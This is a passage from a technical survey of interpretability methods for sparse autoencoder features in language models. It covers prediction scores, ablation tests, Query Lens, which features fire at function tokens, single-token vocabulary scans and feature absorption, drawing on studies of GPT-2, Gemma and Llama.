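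A toy example shows how this affects the two projections. Suppose the embedding of "honey" is (1, 0). An early feature that recognises the word reads and writes along (1, 0). In an untied model, the unembedding column might be (0, 1), and a late feature that predicts the word would read and write along it. In a tied model, the column is also (1, 0), so both features use the same direction.

| Feature | Untied: recognition, prediction | Tied: recognition, prediction |
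|---|---|---|
| recognises "honey" | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| predicts "honey" | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The toy case assumes that each feature reads and writes along the same direction. Real features nearly do in Gemma-2-9B, where Liu and Deng found an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between a feature's encoder column and decoder row. So the two arms of Gemma's U probably contain different features, with recognition features on the left and prediction features on the right.

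GPT-2 also ties its embeddings, and the confusion occurs there in practice. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for features that activate almost exclusively on one word and its variants. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of these are in the first layer, where they recognise the word just read. For 89% of them, the token with the highest prediction score was the word that activates them. Anyone who ranked GPT-2's features by prediction score alone would mistake these for output features. Telling the two kinds apart requires running text through the model to see whether a feature is active at the word or just before it.

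Tying may make this worse by favouring the output side. After fitting a linear map, Lopardo and colleagues found that OLMo's tied matrix resembled an untied model's unembedding (0.719) more than its embedding (0.525). They attribute this to the much stronger training signals that the shared matrix receives from the output layer early in training. A feature that writes a word's shared vector therefore writes something shaped mostly for prediction, even if the feature only recognises the word.

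### Removing the features

A prediction score implies that a feature affects a particular logit, so ablating the feature can test it. Liu and Deng took up to 100 passing features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took the prompt that activates it most, cut the prompt off where the activation peaks and set the feature to zero. They then measured how much the next-token logit of the feature's top-scoring token changed. Each control was a feature from the same layer that failed all three criteria, had a decoder row of nearly the same length and was active at the same position.

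Removing the passing feature changed the logit more than removing its control in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change in each layer was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. If a token had a probability of 0.5, lowering its logit by 0.8 would reduce the probability to 0.31, and lowering it by 7.1 would reduce the probability to less than 0.001. Lowering it by 0.04, a typical change for the Gemma controls, would reduce the probability to 0.49.

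The gap is probably inflated. A feature's contribution depends on both its activation and the length of its decoder row, and the controls match only the length. The passing feature is at its strongest on the chosen prompt, while the control only has to be active. Liu and Deng also report the size of the change without its sign, so the figures don't show whether the logit fell.

Cho and colleagues tested features whose decoder rows align closely with one token's embedding. They addressed both points by using controls with activations within a factor of two of those features' activations and by recording the direction of the change. The token's logit fell significantly more with these features than with the controls in 178 of 208 layer tests. The effects were smaller, averaging −0.26 in the last quarter of Gemma-2-2B, partly because the average covers every position where a feature was active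 in ordinary web text, not just its peak.

Removing a feature can lower the token's logit even if the model doesn't depend on that feature. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one of these features left the token's rank at that layer within twice its original value 98% of the time, apparently because other features carry the same information. In Gemma-2-2B the figure was about 70%, so the result varies with the model and the autoencoder.

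### Effects that pass through later layers

The direct contribution leaves out what later layers do in response to a feature. Some features work mainly by steering attention. By Liu and Deng's measure, about 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B can direct the next layer's attention towards a small set of other features. In at least 93% of pairs, removing such a feature disturbed the attention pattern more than removing a control did. A feature like this may have no words on its prediction list and still help the model predict the right word.

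These indirect effects matter most in early layers. In Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found that removing a single-token feature in the first quarter of the network lowered the token's logit by only 0.02 on average, but disrupted the layers above about seven times as much as removing one in the last quarter.

Indirect effects also depend on the text. If a feature acted only through its direct contribution, removing it would change the logits in the same proportions in every context. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same features in many contexts and found that this rarely happens. A fixed list of tokens can therefore describe only part of what most features do.

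Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, try to include the missing part. A later layer takes in a vector and adds its own response. If a feature changes the incoming vector slightly, by v, the layer passes on v + Jv, where the matrix J describes how its response varies with small changes in its input. Over all the later layers, the prediction scores become

W_Uᵀ (I + J_last) … (I + J_next) v

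where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The ordinary projection drops every J and keeps only v. Multiplied out, the full product has one term for each route through the network. With ten layers left, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, there are 2²⁰ routes, or about a million. The method gets their sum in a single pass without listing them.

For one feature of GPT-2 Small, the ordinary projection gives a jumble of tokens that includes "resil", "SCP" and a row of angle brackets, while Query Lens gives "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests". To test such lists, Lee and colleagues strengthened each feature after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that". They took the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking and counted how many were also in each method's top 25. The average share in GPT-2 Small was 12.6% for the ordinary projection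 and 15.2% for Query Lens. In Gemma-3-270M it was 6.1% and 10.6%, and in Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3-1.7B Query Lens was one or two points higher.

Query Lens is better than the plain projection in all four models, but even its best average is fewer than four correct tokens out of 25. A matching version for the encoder helps more with recognition, raising the share of correctly named trigger tokens in GPT-2 Small from 7.8% to 39.3%.

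The results by depth are more useful for choosing a layer. These are for Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers:

| Layer | Plain projection | One later response at a time | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

The plain projection is nearly useless at layer 7 but is the best of the three by layer 22. Lee and colleagues attribute this reversal to noise, because each J varies with the text, and near the output the remaining indirect effect is too small to make up for that variation. Query Lens also requires running the model on some text to calculate the J matrices, about 33,000 tokens in their experiments. The choice of text matters little. For GPT-2 Small, the lists calculated from three separate samples of text overlapped by 89%.

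The Jacobian lens, which estimates a vector's average effect on later output, can correct a decoder row in a similar way. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to rank tokens for arbitrary directions in the stream. But the version in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) adds up effects on the current position and all later ones, so a high score for "honey" may mean that the model will produce the word some sentences later. This makes the lens less suited to finding features for the next token.

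### Which layers to read before a word

Judging by the weights, the best layers for a pre-target reading run from about two thirds of the way up the model to just below the top, roughly layers 21 to 29 in Llama-3.1-8B and 28 to 38 in Gemma-2-9B. Prediction features are common there, and the plain projection describes them about as well as the more elaborate methods do. In Liu and Deng's ablations on Gemma-2-9B, the median change in the logit grew from 0.8 at layer 20 to 7.1 at layer 40. Liu and colleagues generated descriptions of features automatically at five depths, and their first drafts matched a feature's effect on the output better at layer 24 (a score of 0.47) than at layer 0 (0.23).

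Some apparent support for this pattern is circular. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses a language model to describe features. The instructions given to that model include the expectation that deep layers contain output features, so its descriptions can't confirm that they do.

The case for stopping below the top layers is weaker. In Llama, the effect of an ablation on the whole next-token distribution peaked at layer 22 and had fallen by more than half at layer 30, but in Gemma it was still growing at layer 40. Liu and Deng chose two thirds of the depth for their thresholds because they considered later layers too specialised. Features at the very top also add little to the logits, which already show the model's prediction. But Riccio and Maturo found that most predictions settle only in the top fifth of the network, which favours the upper end of the range.

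Late layers have a further advantage in models with tied embeddings. Cho and colleagues found that single-token features in Gemma are spread mainly over layers 0 to 4. Well above those layers, a high prediction score for "honey" is less likely to come from a feature that only recognises the word.

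## What running text shows: which features are active just before a word

The weights show which features could favour a word. To find out which of them are active just before the word, a researcher has to run the model on text and check the features at the preceding token. In English, that token is often a function word such as "the", "of" or "a".

### What function words activate

In the ByteDance study *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) propose that function tokens activate whichever features of the context best predict what comes next. They choose these tokens by frequency rather than grammar, adding the most common ones first until the set covers 40% of a large body of text, which takes 122 tokens. Most are articles, prepositions, pronouns and punctuation marks, but the list also includes digits and words such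 as "people" and "time".

They ran Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 documents, about 5 million tokens in all, and passed the residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31 through autoencoders with about a million features each. Then they built a graph with tokens on one side and features on the other. A token has a link to a feature if it activates that feature at least once anywhere in the text. Depending on the layer, 88–92% of the features have at least one link, and a few very common tokens reach a large share of them:

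| Tokens included | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 23% | 51% | 37% |
| Full stop and comma | 32% | 62% | 50% |
| Full stop, comma and "the" | 37% | 67% | 55% |
| The ten most frequent tokens | 49% | 76% | 68% |

These figures heavily favour common tokens. A link counts once, whether the token activated the feature once or 10,000 times, and the graph doesn't adjust for how often each token occurs. In the study's frequency table, the full stop makes up 2.3% of text, or roughly 115,000 occurrences in 5 million tokens. If 100 features are active at each occurrence, the full stop has 11.5 million chances to form a link. A word that occurs 50 times has only 5,000 chances, so it can link to at most 0.5% of a million features, regardless of what its vectors contain. A fairer comparison would sample the same number of occurrences for function words and content words.

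Frequency can't explain the differences between layers, though, because the same tokens occur equally often in all of them. The autoencoders may differ in how many features they activate per token, which could account for some of the gap. But the rise from layer 9 to layer 20 also fits the shift described earlier, in which the stream starts out representing the token just read. At layer 9, the vector at a full stop may still represent mainly the full stop, while by layer 20 it represents more of the preceding text.

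Zhang and colleagues also followed three features through individual prompts, using layer 26 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. In "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of Russia?", a "speak Chinese" feature first activates at "Chinese" and a "Russia" feature at "Russia". Later function tokens, including the line break just before the model's answer, activate them again. When "UK" replaces "Russia", the same function tokens activate a different combination of features.

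The selection method partly guarantees the result at the line break, because a feature had to be active at a line break to be chosen. For each trait, the researchers took the vector at the final line break of one prompt and ranked its features by activation. They then searched for the smallest group of top features that produced the trait in other prompts. They didn't select features for activity at other function tokens, so that result isn't built into the method, but three features in two prompts are a small sample.

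The example also shows that a feature active just before a word isn't necessarily a feature for that word. The correct answer after the line break is the Chinese name for Moscow, but the features active at the line break include "Russia" and "speak Chinese". When the researchers added the "Russia" feature at the line break of other prompts, it favoured quite different words depending on the question. The model answered "Russia" when asked where Mount Fuji is, and Moscow State University when asked to name a university.

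Predictions at function words also tend to be uncertain. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch and measured its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Loss was highest for content tokens that followed function tokens, at 4.27, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.4%. For content tokens that followed other content tokens, it was 3.08, or about 4.6%. A probability cut-off of 0.1, as in the "honey" example, would probably discard many of the positions just before a content word. The remaining positions may still hold features for several candidates.

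Later evidence suggests that the importance of function tokens varies between models. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, replaced function tokens with line breaks and measured the probability of a content word further on. As a control, they replaced the same number of content tokens. Replacing prepositions did more harm than the control at 16 of 21 distances in OPT-1.3B, at 7 of 20 in GPT-2, and at none in Llama-3.2-1B. The test is rough, because a line break is itself on the ByteDance list of function tokens and repeated runs with the same settings differed by up to a factor of two.

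Dangal and Shakya also made models pay 16–24% more attention to function tokens, but this did not reliably improve the models' predictions. They conclude that function tokens contribute through what the model computes at them, not through the attention they receive. A reading taken just before the target word is compatible with either view, because the model has to make its prediction at the last token, whatever that token is.

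### Sorting features by where they peak

One prompt is rarely enough to tell what a feature does at a function word. Birardi's 2025 paper, the source of the "say capital" feature described earlier, therefore compares features across five varied prompts. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes the method more fully. Birardi and Paulo start from "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and have a language model write variations on it, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". In the original prompt, the "say capital" feature activates at "is", with a value of only 3.6, and without the variations it would look like a detector for that word.

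A feature counts as a "say X" feature if it meets three conditions:

- In at least 90% of the prompts where it is active, its highest activation falls on a function word. With only five prompts, that in effect means all of them.
- Its highest activation on a function word exceeds its highest on a content word by at least half of its overall maximum. A feature that reaches 60 on "is" and 30 on "Texas" just passes, since (60 − 30)/60 = 50%.
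- It is in layer 7 or later.

The last condition excludes layers 0 to 6, which makes it hard to learn from the rule where these features occur. Birardi's 2025 paper gives a mean layer of 16.4 for 14 features, most of them "say X" features, that failed to transfer from the Dallas prompt to one about Oakland. That mean doesn't show that such features occur late in the network, because Gemma-2-2B's layers run from 0 to 25 and features distributed evenly over layers 7 to 25 would have a mean of (7 + 25)/2 = 16. Birardi and Paulo defend the condition by reporting that this behaviour appears only in the later half of the network, but layer 7 is little more than a quarter of the way up. The weights give better evidence that features predicting particular words are common in late layers.

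The activations also don't fully support the features' names. The "say capital" feature peaks at about 63 before "capital", but it also reaches 26.3 on "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and 20.9 on "the" before "seat of government". These numbers would fit a feature that promotes both the word "capital" and the names of capitals, or one that tracks the topic of capitals wherever an answer is expected.

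A "say founder" feature in layer 11 is a clearer case. Its highest activation, 22.4, comes at the end of "The company that makes Oracle Database was founded by", where the model should produce a person's name. In two prompts that end in the word "founder", it reaches only 3.1 and 2.3. Both times it activates on "is", at least one word too early to predict "founder", and there is no visible activation on the token directly before "founder". "A founder's name comes next" would be a better description.

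The way the method names features is part of the problem. It starts at the function word where a feature is most active and searches up to seven tokens for a content word, which may not be the next word. It searches forwards from "is" and "the", but backwards from "of", to the noun that "of" depends on. That noun may describe what the feature is about, but an output feature active at "of" can only promote words that come after it.

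The 2025 paper validates its groups of features by correlation alone. Birardi and Paulo added interventions, but they acknowledge that they refined the thresholds on pilot cases and did not measure how much the labels depend on those thresholds. Varying the prompts is the most useful part of the method for reading the model just before a target word. If a feature is active before "capital" whether the preceding word is "the", "a" or "this", it is less likely to be a detector for any of those three words.

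### An early example in a one-layer model

Researchers described features by the words they predict before anyone applied these methods to larger models. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the feed-forward activations of a one-layer model. Such a model has no later layers to change a feature's effect, so each feature influences the logits directly. The team found that every feature could be understood both by what activates it and by which words it makes more likely. One feature predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Features for Australia, Canada and Africa predict places in those regions, but only where the grammar allows a place name.

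Another feature is most active on "the" in mathematical text and promotes words such as "denominator" and "latter". It also responds to "special" and "this", which can come before the same kinds of words, so it depends on both the topic and the grammatical position. A larger autoencoder, with 16,384 features, has more specific versions. One for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier" after "the", and one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

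Bricken and colleagues suggest that such combinations may be real features of the model because they allow sharper predictions than separate features for the topic and the slot. Suppose an "after *the*" feature adds 2 to the logit of every noun, and a "physics" feature adds 2 to the logit of every physics word. "Spacetime" gets 4, but "banana" and "accelerates" get 2 each. A single feature for "the" in physics text could add 4 to "spacetime" and nothing to the other two.

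### What else could be active before "coffee"

A feature that is active just before "coffee" may therefore have little to do with "coffee" in particular. The table below gives invented activations for five features at the last token of each of six texts.

| Text so far | Next word | Cafés | A substance is due | Say tea | Last token was "of" | Say coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The barista handed him a cup of | coffee | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
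| The barista handed him a list of | prices | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The builder handed him a bag of | cement | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The monk handed him a cup of | tea | 0 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| She climbed to the top of | the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| He can't start work without his morning | coffee | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The café feature follows the topic of the text, like the bee feature in the "honey" example. The sentence about a list of prices shows this, because the feature stays at 6 although the next word changes. Topic features are hard to avoid, since much of the information in a vector comes from earlier text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the vectors of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the vector at a given position. Some of that is automatic, because in a space of 2,500 dimensions, any 500 independent directions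 account for about a fifth of the variance in a random vector.

Lubana and colleagues propose replacing the standard autoencoder with a method that splits each vector into a part predictable from earlier vectors and a part that is new. This helps separate a slowly changing topic from what the latest token adds. But it doesn't isolate the prediction of "coffee", because that prediction may depend on both "barista" and "cup of".

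**The grammatical slot.** The second feature is active wherever the next word is expected to name a substance, as after "a bag of" in the builder's sentence. The mathematical "the" feature is a real example. Slot features may be especially prominent in middle layers. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), predictions of function words settle in earlier layers than predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives. At layer 10, the top-ranked token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark. If a model also determines the kind of word before the particular noun, a reading at a middle layer could find the slot feature but miss "say coffee".

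"Say tea" is active in the barista's sentence because the model still assigns "tea" some probability. Selecting only sentences that continue with "coffee" doesn't remove it, since the vector at "of" is the same whichever word follows. In the monk's sentence, where tea is more likely, "say tea" rises from 2 to 7 while "say coffee" falls from 7 to 1. The prediction scores that Liu and Deng calculate from the weights are a quicker check, because "tea" should be near the top of this feature's list.

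A feature for hot drinks in general is harder to classify. It would be active in both sentences and promote both words, so it helps explain why the model gives "coffee" a higher probability than "cement", but not why it gives "coffee" a higher probability than "tea". Whether it belongs in the results depends on which comparison the researcher wants to explain.

The fourth feature just responds to the previous word, "of". It is equally active after "She climbed to the top of", which has nothing to do with drinks. Features like this can dominate a ranking unless the controls end in the same token as the target sentences. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that between 30% and 78% of the features ranked highest for reasoning depended heavily on a small set of tokens, with the share varying by model, layer and dataset. Some features that seem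 to mark reasoning may just respond to words that are common in it.

An apparent previous-word feature may be a mixture of predictions that a small autoencoder cannot separate. In their smallest autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues found features that seemed to respond to every instance of a single token, such as the " P" that begins "Pattern". In larger autoencoders, several features replaced the " P" feature, responding to " P" in different contexts and promoting different endings.

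*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) sorts groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by their effect on the next token, and its categories suggest two more reasons a feature might be active just before a word. Some groups repeat a name or term from earlier in the prompt. In "She finished her coffee and ordered another", such a feature might be active simply because "coffee" has already appeared. If so, changing "coffee" to "soup" should leave the feature active but change the prediction to "soup". Other groups promote one token in unrelated contexts, often wrongly. A feature that did this for "coffee" would also be active in unrelated text.

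Even with good control sentences, averaging can hide what they reveal. Over the four controls in the table, the café feature has a mean of 1.5, which leaves it a contrast score of 4.5. That puts it second, behind "say coffee" at 6.75, although the sentence about prices showed plainly that it tracks the topic. A stricter score subtracts the highest control activation instead of the mean:

| Feature | Contrast with the mean | Contrast with the highest control |
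|---|---|---|
| Cafés | 4.5 | 0 |
| A substance is due | 2.5 | 0 |
| Say tea | 0.25 | −5 |
| Last token was "of" | 0 | 0 |
| Say coffee | 6.75 | 6 |

The drawback is that one poor control can now eliminate the right feature. If the model also assigns a high probability to "coffee" after "The monk handed him a cup of", the "say coffee" feature will be active there and its score will fall sharply. Checking the probability of "coffee" in every control sentence, as well as in the target sentences, helps catch this problem.

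The four controls can't distinguish "say coffee" from a feature that combines a topic with a slot, like the ones in the one-layer model. For example, a feature that is active only when the text is about a café and the next word is likely to be a drink would reach 6 in the barista's first sentence and zero in all the controls, so it would score as well as "say coffee" on the stricter measure. The last sentence in the first table separates the two. It keeps "coffee" as the next word but removes the café, the cup and the "of", so the combined feature would drop to zero while "say coffee" stays at 6.

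A zero in that sentence is not conclusive, though, because a large autoencoder may have several "say coffee" features for different contexts. Similarly, one of Bricken and colleagues' larger autoencoders had over a hundred features for "the". One "say coffee" feature might be active only in text about cafés and still promote "coffee" far more than any other word. Its prediction scores could distinguish it from the combined feature, which should also give "tea" and "juice" high scores.

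## What scans of single tokens show: which features respond and which stay silent

Researchers were feeding single words to language models before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on those models. In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings* (2020), Bommasani, Davis and Cardie compared two ways of getting one vector per word: encoding the word alone, and averaging its vectors over many sentences. The averages did better on tests of word similarity. Vulić and colleagues found broadly similar results in six languages in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (2020). Both teams read the model at the word itself, so their results show that removing context can make a word's vector less useful, but not what happens when the model is read one token earlier. They also evaluated only whole vectors, whereas an autoencoder can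 show which parts of a vector are missing.

### Counting silent features

Nearly every feature is silent on any one input, with or without context. Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) describes a widely used set of autoencoders, each with 24,576 features. At layer 8, each token activates about 65 features on average, and the other 99.7% are silent.

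The share of features that do not activate on any token in the vocabulary is more informative. If 65 features were active on each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, a full scan would produce about 3.3 million activations, an average of roughly 130 per feature, so we would need to explain why a feature had none.

A feature may stay silent in a scan just because it is rare. According to Bloom, most features in a healthy autoencoder are active on between one token in 1,000 and one in 100,000. A feature active at random on one token in 10,000 would have a 0.7% chance of staying silent through 50,257 tokens, and at one in 100,000 the chance would be 60%. The share of features that stay silent on the same amount of ordinary text would therefore be a good baseline, but no published scan seems to report it.

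### A scan of GPT-2's vocabulary

Dooms and Wilhelm fed GPT-2 Small every token in its vocabulary, one at a time with a start token in front, and recorded which features of Bloom's layer 8 autoencoder responded. Of the 24,576 features, 76% (about 18,700) responded to at least one token and 24% (about 5,900) responded to none. Dooms and Wilhelm give no activation threshold for this count, so the 18,700 may include features that barely responded.

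They also checked whether the scan predicts which tokens activate a feature in longer texts. Among the features that responded, the strongest token in the scan was correct for 39%, and at least one token was correct for 66%. As shares of all the features in the layer, the results look like this:

| Result of the scan | Share of features | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No response to any token | 24% | 5,900 |
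| Responds, but to none of the right tokens | 26% | 6,350 |
| Responds to at least one right token | 50% | 12,330 |

The scan gives a usable trigger for about half the features. The 26% in the middle row may cause more trouble than the silent ones, because a researcher who probes a single word can see that a silent feature is missing from the list but can't see that an active feature is listed for the wrong reason.

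Some features respond to short phrases but not to any single token. Dooms and Wilhelm also tested 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens. A minority of the layer's features responded to none of them, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings than the rest. The size of this minority is uncertain. In the paper, 24% of features respond to no single token, but in a blog post about the same work, Dooms and Wilhelm write that about 24% respond to no short sequence. If both figures are right, almost every feature that responds to a short sequence also responds to some single token, which would be surprising.

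Their own hand-made list of 21 features from this layer suggests the opposite. Thirteen look like detectors for one token or a group of tokens, such as "recipe", "told", or the group "weeks", "months" and "years". But one feature responds to whatever token follows "sorry" or "apologize", and another to the "s" in expressions like "20s". A single-token scan would probably miss what the "s" feature is for, because the model would see the "s" without a number before it.

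### Features that belong to one word

A feature that responds to a token fed in alone may also respond to many other tokens, so it isn't necessarily reserved for that one. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an ICLR 2026 study of 3.5 million features in five models, finds that features reserved for one word, which it calls single-token features, become rarer in larger models.

Cho and colleagues, who use six models, spell out a test for such features. They take the 20 places in a body of text where a feature is most active and set three conditions:

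- One word, ignoring capitals and leading spaces, fills at least 60% of the 20 places.
- The highest activation exceeds the next highest by at least 30% of its own value.
- The token is a complete word with a space in front, not a fragment.

In GPT-2 Small, 364 features pass Cho and colleagues' test for single-token features. The first layer contains 91% of them, and the other eleven layers have about 33 in total, or three per layer. At layer 8 alone, Dooms and Wilhelm found about 18,700 features that respond to a lone token, so very few of those can be single-token features in Cho and colleagues' sense. Feeding the model "honey" alone will probably activate mostly features at that layer that "honey" shares with other words.

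The test is also very strict, in one respect oddly so. A feature that is active only on "honey", with top activations of 10.0, 9.8 and 9.7, fails even though the same word fills all 20 places, because the gap between the top two activations is only (10.0 − 9.8)/10.0, or 2%. The more consistently a feature responds to its word, the more likely it is to fail this condition. The condition about complete words matters even more. Without it, 4,227 features pass instead of 364, so most of the features that depend on a single token respond to fragments or to words without a leading space.

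Comparisons between sets of autoencoders also need care. The ICLR study reports that single-token features are about 46 times as common in the first layer of GemmaScope, a public set of autoencoders for Gemma models, as in LlamaScope, the equivalent for Llama. Cho and colleagues explain that their test finds almost no such features in LlamaScope because a conversion after training altered its autoencoders' activations. When they looked for decoder rows that match one token's embedding, they found 2,872 candidates in Llama-3.1-8B, all of which activated on the matching token at least once in 4,096 stretches of web text.

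### An autoencoder that doesn't need to recognise the token

Dooms and Wilhelm regard features that only rebuild the last token as wasted capacity. They blame them partly on the training text, which over-represents short sequences, and designed an autoencoder that can do without them. Its encoder works as before. Its decoder adds a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary:

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec + T(t)

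Here t is the token just read and T(t) is its row in the table. Each row starts as a scaled copy of the vector the token produces when it appears alone after a start token, and training then adjusts it. At "honey" in a sentence about bees, the table supplies what "honey" would produce in any sentence, and the features have to add what the context about bees contributes. If the table held the full vector for every lone token, the features would have nothing to add for a lone "honey".

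In all the versions they tried, fewer than 5% of the features responded to any single token. With 12,288 features per autoencoder, that is fewer than about 610. This figure and the 76% for Bloom's autoencoder measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the table removed nearly all responses to single tokens.

The 5% figure comes from a test that counts only activations above 5, and weaker responses almost certainly exist. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the table works well when it starts at half strength, and after training it still supplies only about 50–60% of a lone token's vector in the layers they report for GPT-2. The features have to rebuild the rest, either through a few hundred strong responses or through many that are too weak for the test to count. The TopK versions keep k features active on every input, including lone tokens.

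The scan results also depend on autoencoder size and on dead features, which count as silent regardless of the table. Bloom's autoencoder has twice as many features, and Dooms and Wilhelm found that larger autoencoders have more features reserved for a few specific tokens. Their altered autoencoders also had more dead features than ordinary ones, between 10% and 50% across layers 5 to 10, with the share falling at later layers.

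A fairer comparison is between the altered autoencoder and an ordinary one trained in the same way. The altered version's encoder columns were much less similar to the vectors of lone tokens. In a blind rating of 20 features from each autoencoder, on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), the average complexity for the TopK design rose from 1.7 in the ordinary version to 3.0 in the altered one. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the lower similarity. Both autoencoders read the same GPT-2 vectors, so how many features stay silent on lone words depends on the autoencoder's design as well as on the model.

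### Why a feature stays silent

A feature can be silent on the target word alone, or on every token in the vocabulary. The usual causes don't all produce both kinds of silence:

| Cause | Silent on the target word alone | Silent on every token alone | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong position | Yes | Not necessarily | Read the token before the word |
| Missing context | Yes | Often | Add earlier words until the feature activates |
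| Dead feature | Yes | Yes | Run a large sample of ordinary text |
| Absorption | Yes | Rarely | Look for a narrower feature that is active instead |

Probing "Kong" alone will miss a feature that is active at "Hong" and predicts "Kong". A scan of the whole vocabulary, which includes "Hong", may find it.

Results from Liu and colleagues give a rough idea of how often a feature promotes something other than what activates it. They built a language-model agent that describes what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, then tests and revises both descriptions. Both descriptions passed the tests for 215 features in Gemma-2-2B. Only 29.3% of these features promoted the same concept that activated them. Another 63.7% promoted a different but related concept, and the agent found no clear connection for the remaining 7%.

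One feature in layer 12 responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". Another, in layer 6, responds to trucks and promotes "load" and "freight". Feeding the model "Malibu" alone would probably not activate the tourism feature, even though that feature can help the model produce the word. The percentages are approximate, since two researchers who independently labelled 40 features agreed on the type of link for only 70% of them.

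A full scan can still help find output features if combined with the prediction scores described earlier. For "Malibu", a researcher could pick the features whose decoder rows favour the word, then look up which single tokens activate them. That should recover output features that need only one word of context. The scan will still miss features that need a longer context, such as "The barista handed him a cup of".

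A feature can stay silent on a single token because it also needs an earlier word. One layer-18 feature needed "Despite" before the token, and even then only about one token in 6,600 activated it. A random sample of 50,000 tokens produced four activations. The feature therefore depends on both words, and a researcher who tried a few likely tokens after "Despite" could easily have missed it. Adding a word also moves the token from second place to third, so a careful test would try other words in the same slot to rule out an effect of position.

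Another feature in layer 18 was active mostly on "the" in 45 text examples from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, but "the" alone does not activate it. The scan of single tokens found 22 that do, including "InThe", "inthe" and the Italian words "Nella" and "Nei", which mean "in the". The feature probably responds to the phrase "in the". English usually splits that phrase into two tokens, so "the" alone lacks the "in", while Italian fits both into one token.

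Dooms and Wilhelm measure how much context a feature needs by taking the text in which it is most active, cutting that text down to its last token, and then restoring the earlier tokens one at a time. They record the length at which the feature first becomes active and the length at which it reaches 90% of its full activation. In layer 5, every feature they tested became active with very little text, while features in layer 10 often needed more. The same test would work for features found by reading the model just before the target word. If a supposed "say coffee" feature is already active on "of" alone, it probably has little to do with coffee.

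Dead features can't explain the 24% of features that stay silent at layer 8 of GPT-2, because Bloom's statistics list 100% of that layer's features as alive. Rounding could hide a dozen dead features, but not all 5,900 silent ones. In the first layer, only 80% of features are alive, so at least a fifth would stay silent in a scan whether or not the words were fed in alone. Any count of silent features should first exclude those that are also silent on a large sample of text.

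Sometimes a general feature does not activate on a word it should respond to because a narrower feature activates in its place. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) attributes this effect, called absorption, to the penalty on activations used to train autoencoders.

Suppose the direction (1, 0) means "starts with S" and (0, 1) means "the word *short*". The vector for "sand" is then (1, 0) and the vector for "short" is (1, 1). With one feature for each direction, "short" needs two activations of 1, which gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the "short" feature instead learns the direction (0.71, 0.71), one activation of 1.41 rebuilds (1, 1) exactly and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The S feature can stay inactive on "short" if its encoder column is (1, −1), which gives 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short".

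| Word | Separate features: S, short | With absorption: S, short |
|---|---|---|
| sand | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| short | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct the vectors perfectly, so training tends toward the one with the lower sparsity penalty. As a result, the S feature has a gap in its coverage that you couldn't predict from its other activations.

In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that is active on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where a feature for "short" is active instead. The "short" feature's decoder row has only about a fifth of the S feature's alignment with the direction for "starts with S", but its activation is about five times as strong, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but removing it didn't make much difference once the S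 direction had been taken out of it.

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The reported count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely silent and a single narrower feature clearly replaces it. The count also excludes layers after 17, because by then attention has moved the information about the first letter to a later position.

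Absorption usually affects particular words, so it can explain few of the features that are silent on the whole vocabulary. It matters more when someone probes one word, finds a feature silent, and concludes that the model has not represented the general concept. Reading one token earlier doesn't remove the problem, because a feature for "a drink comes next" could be silent before "coffee" if the "say coffee" feature has absorbed it.

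### What lone words are good for

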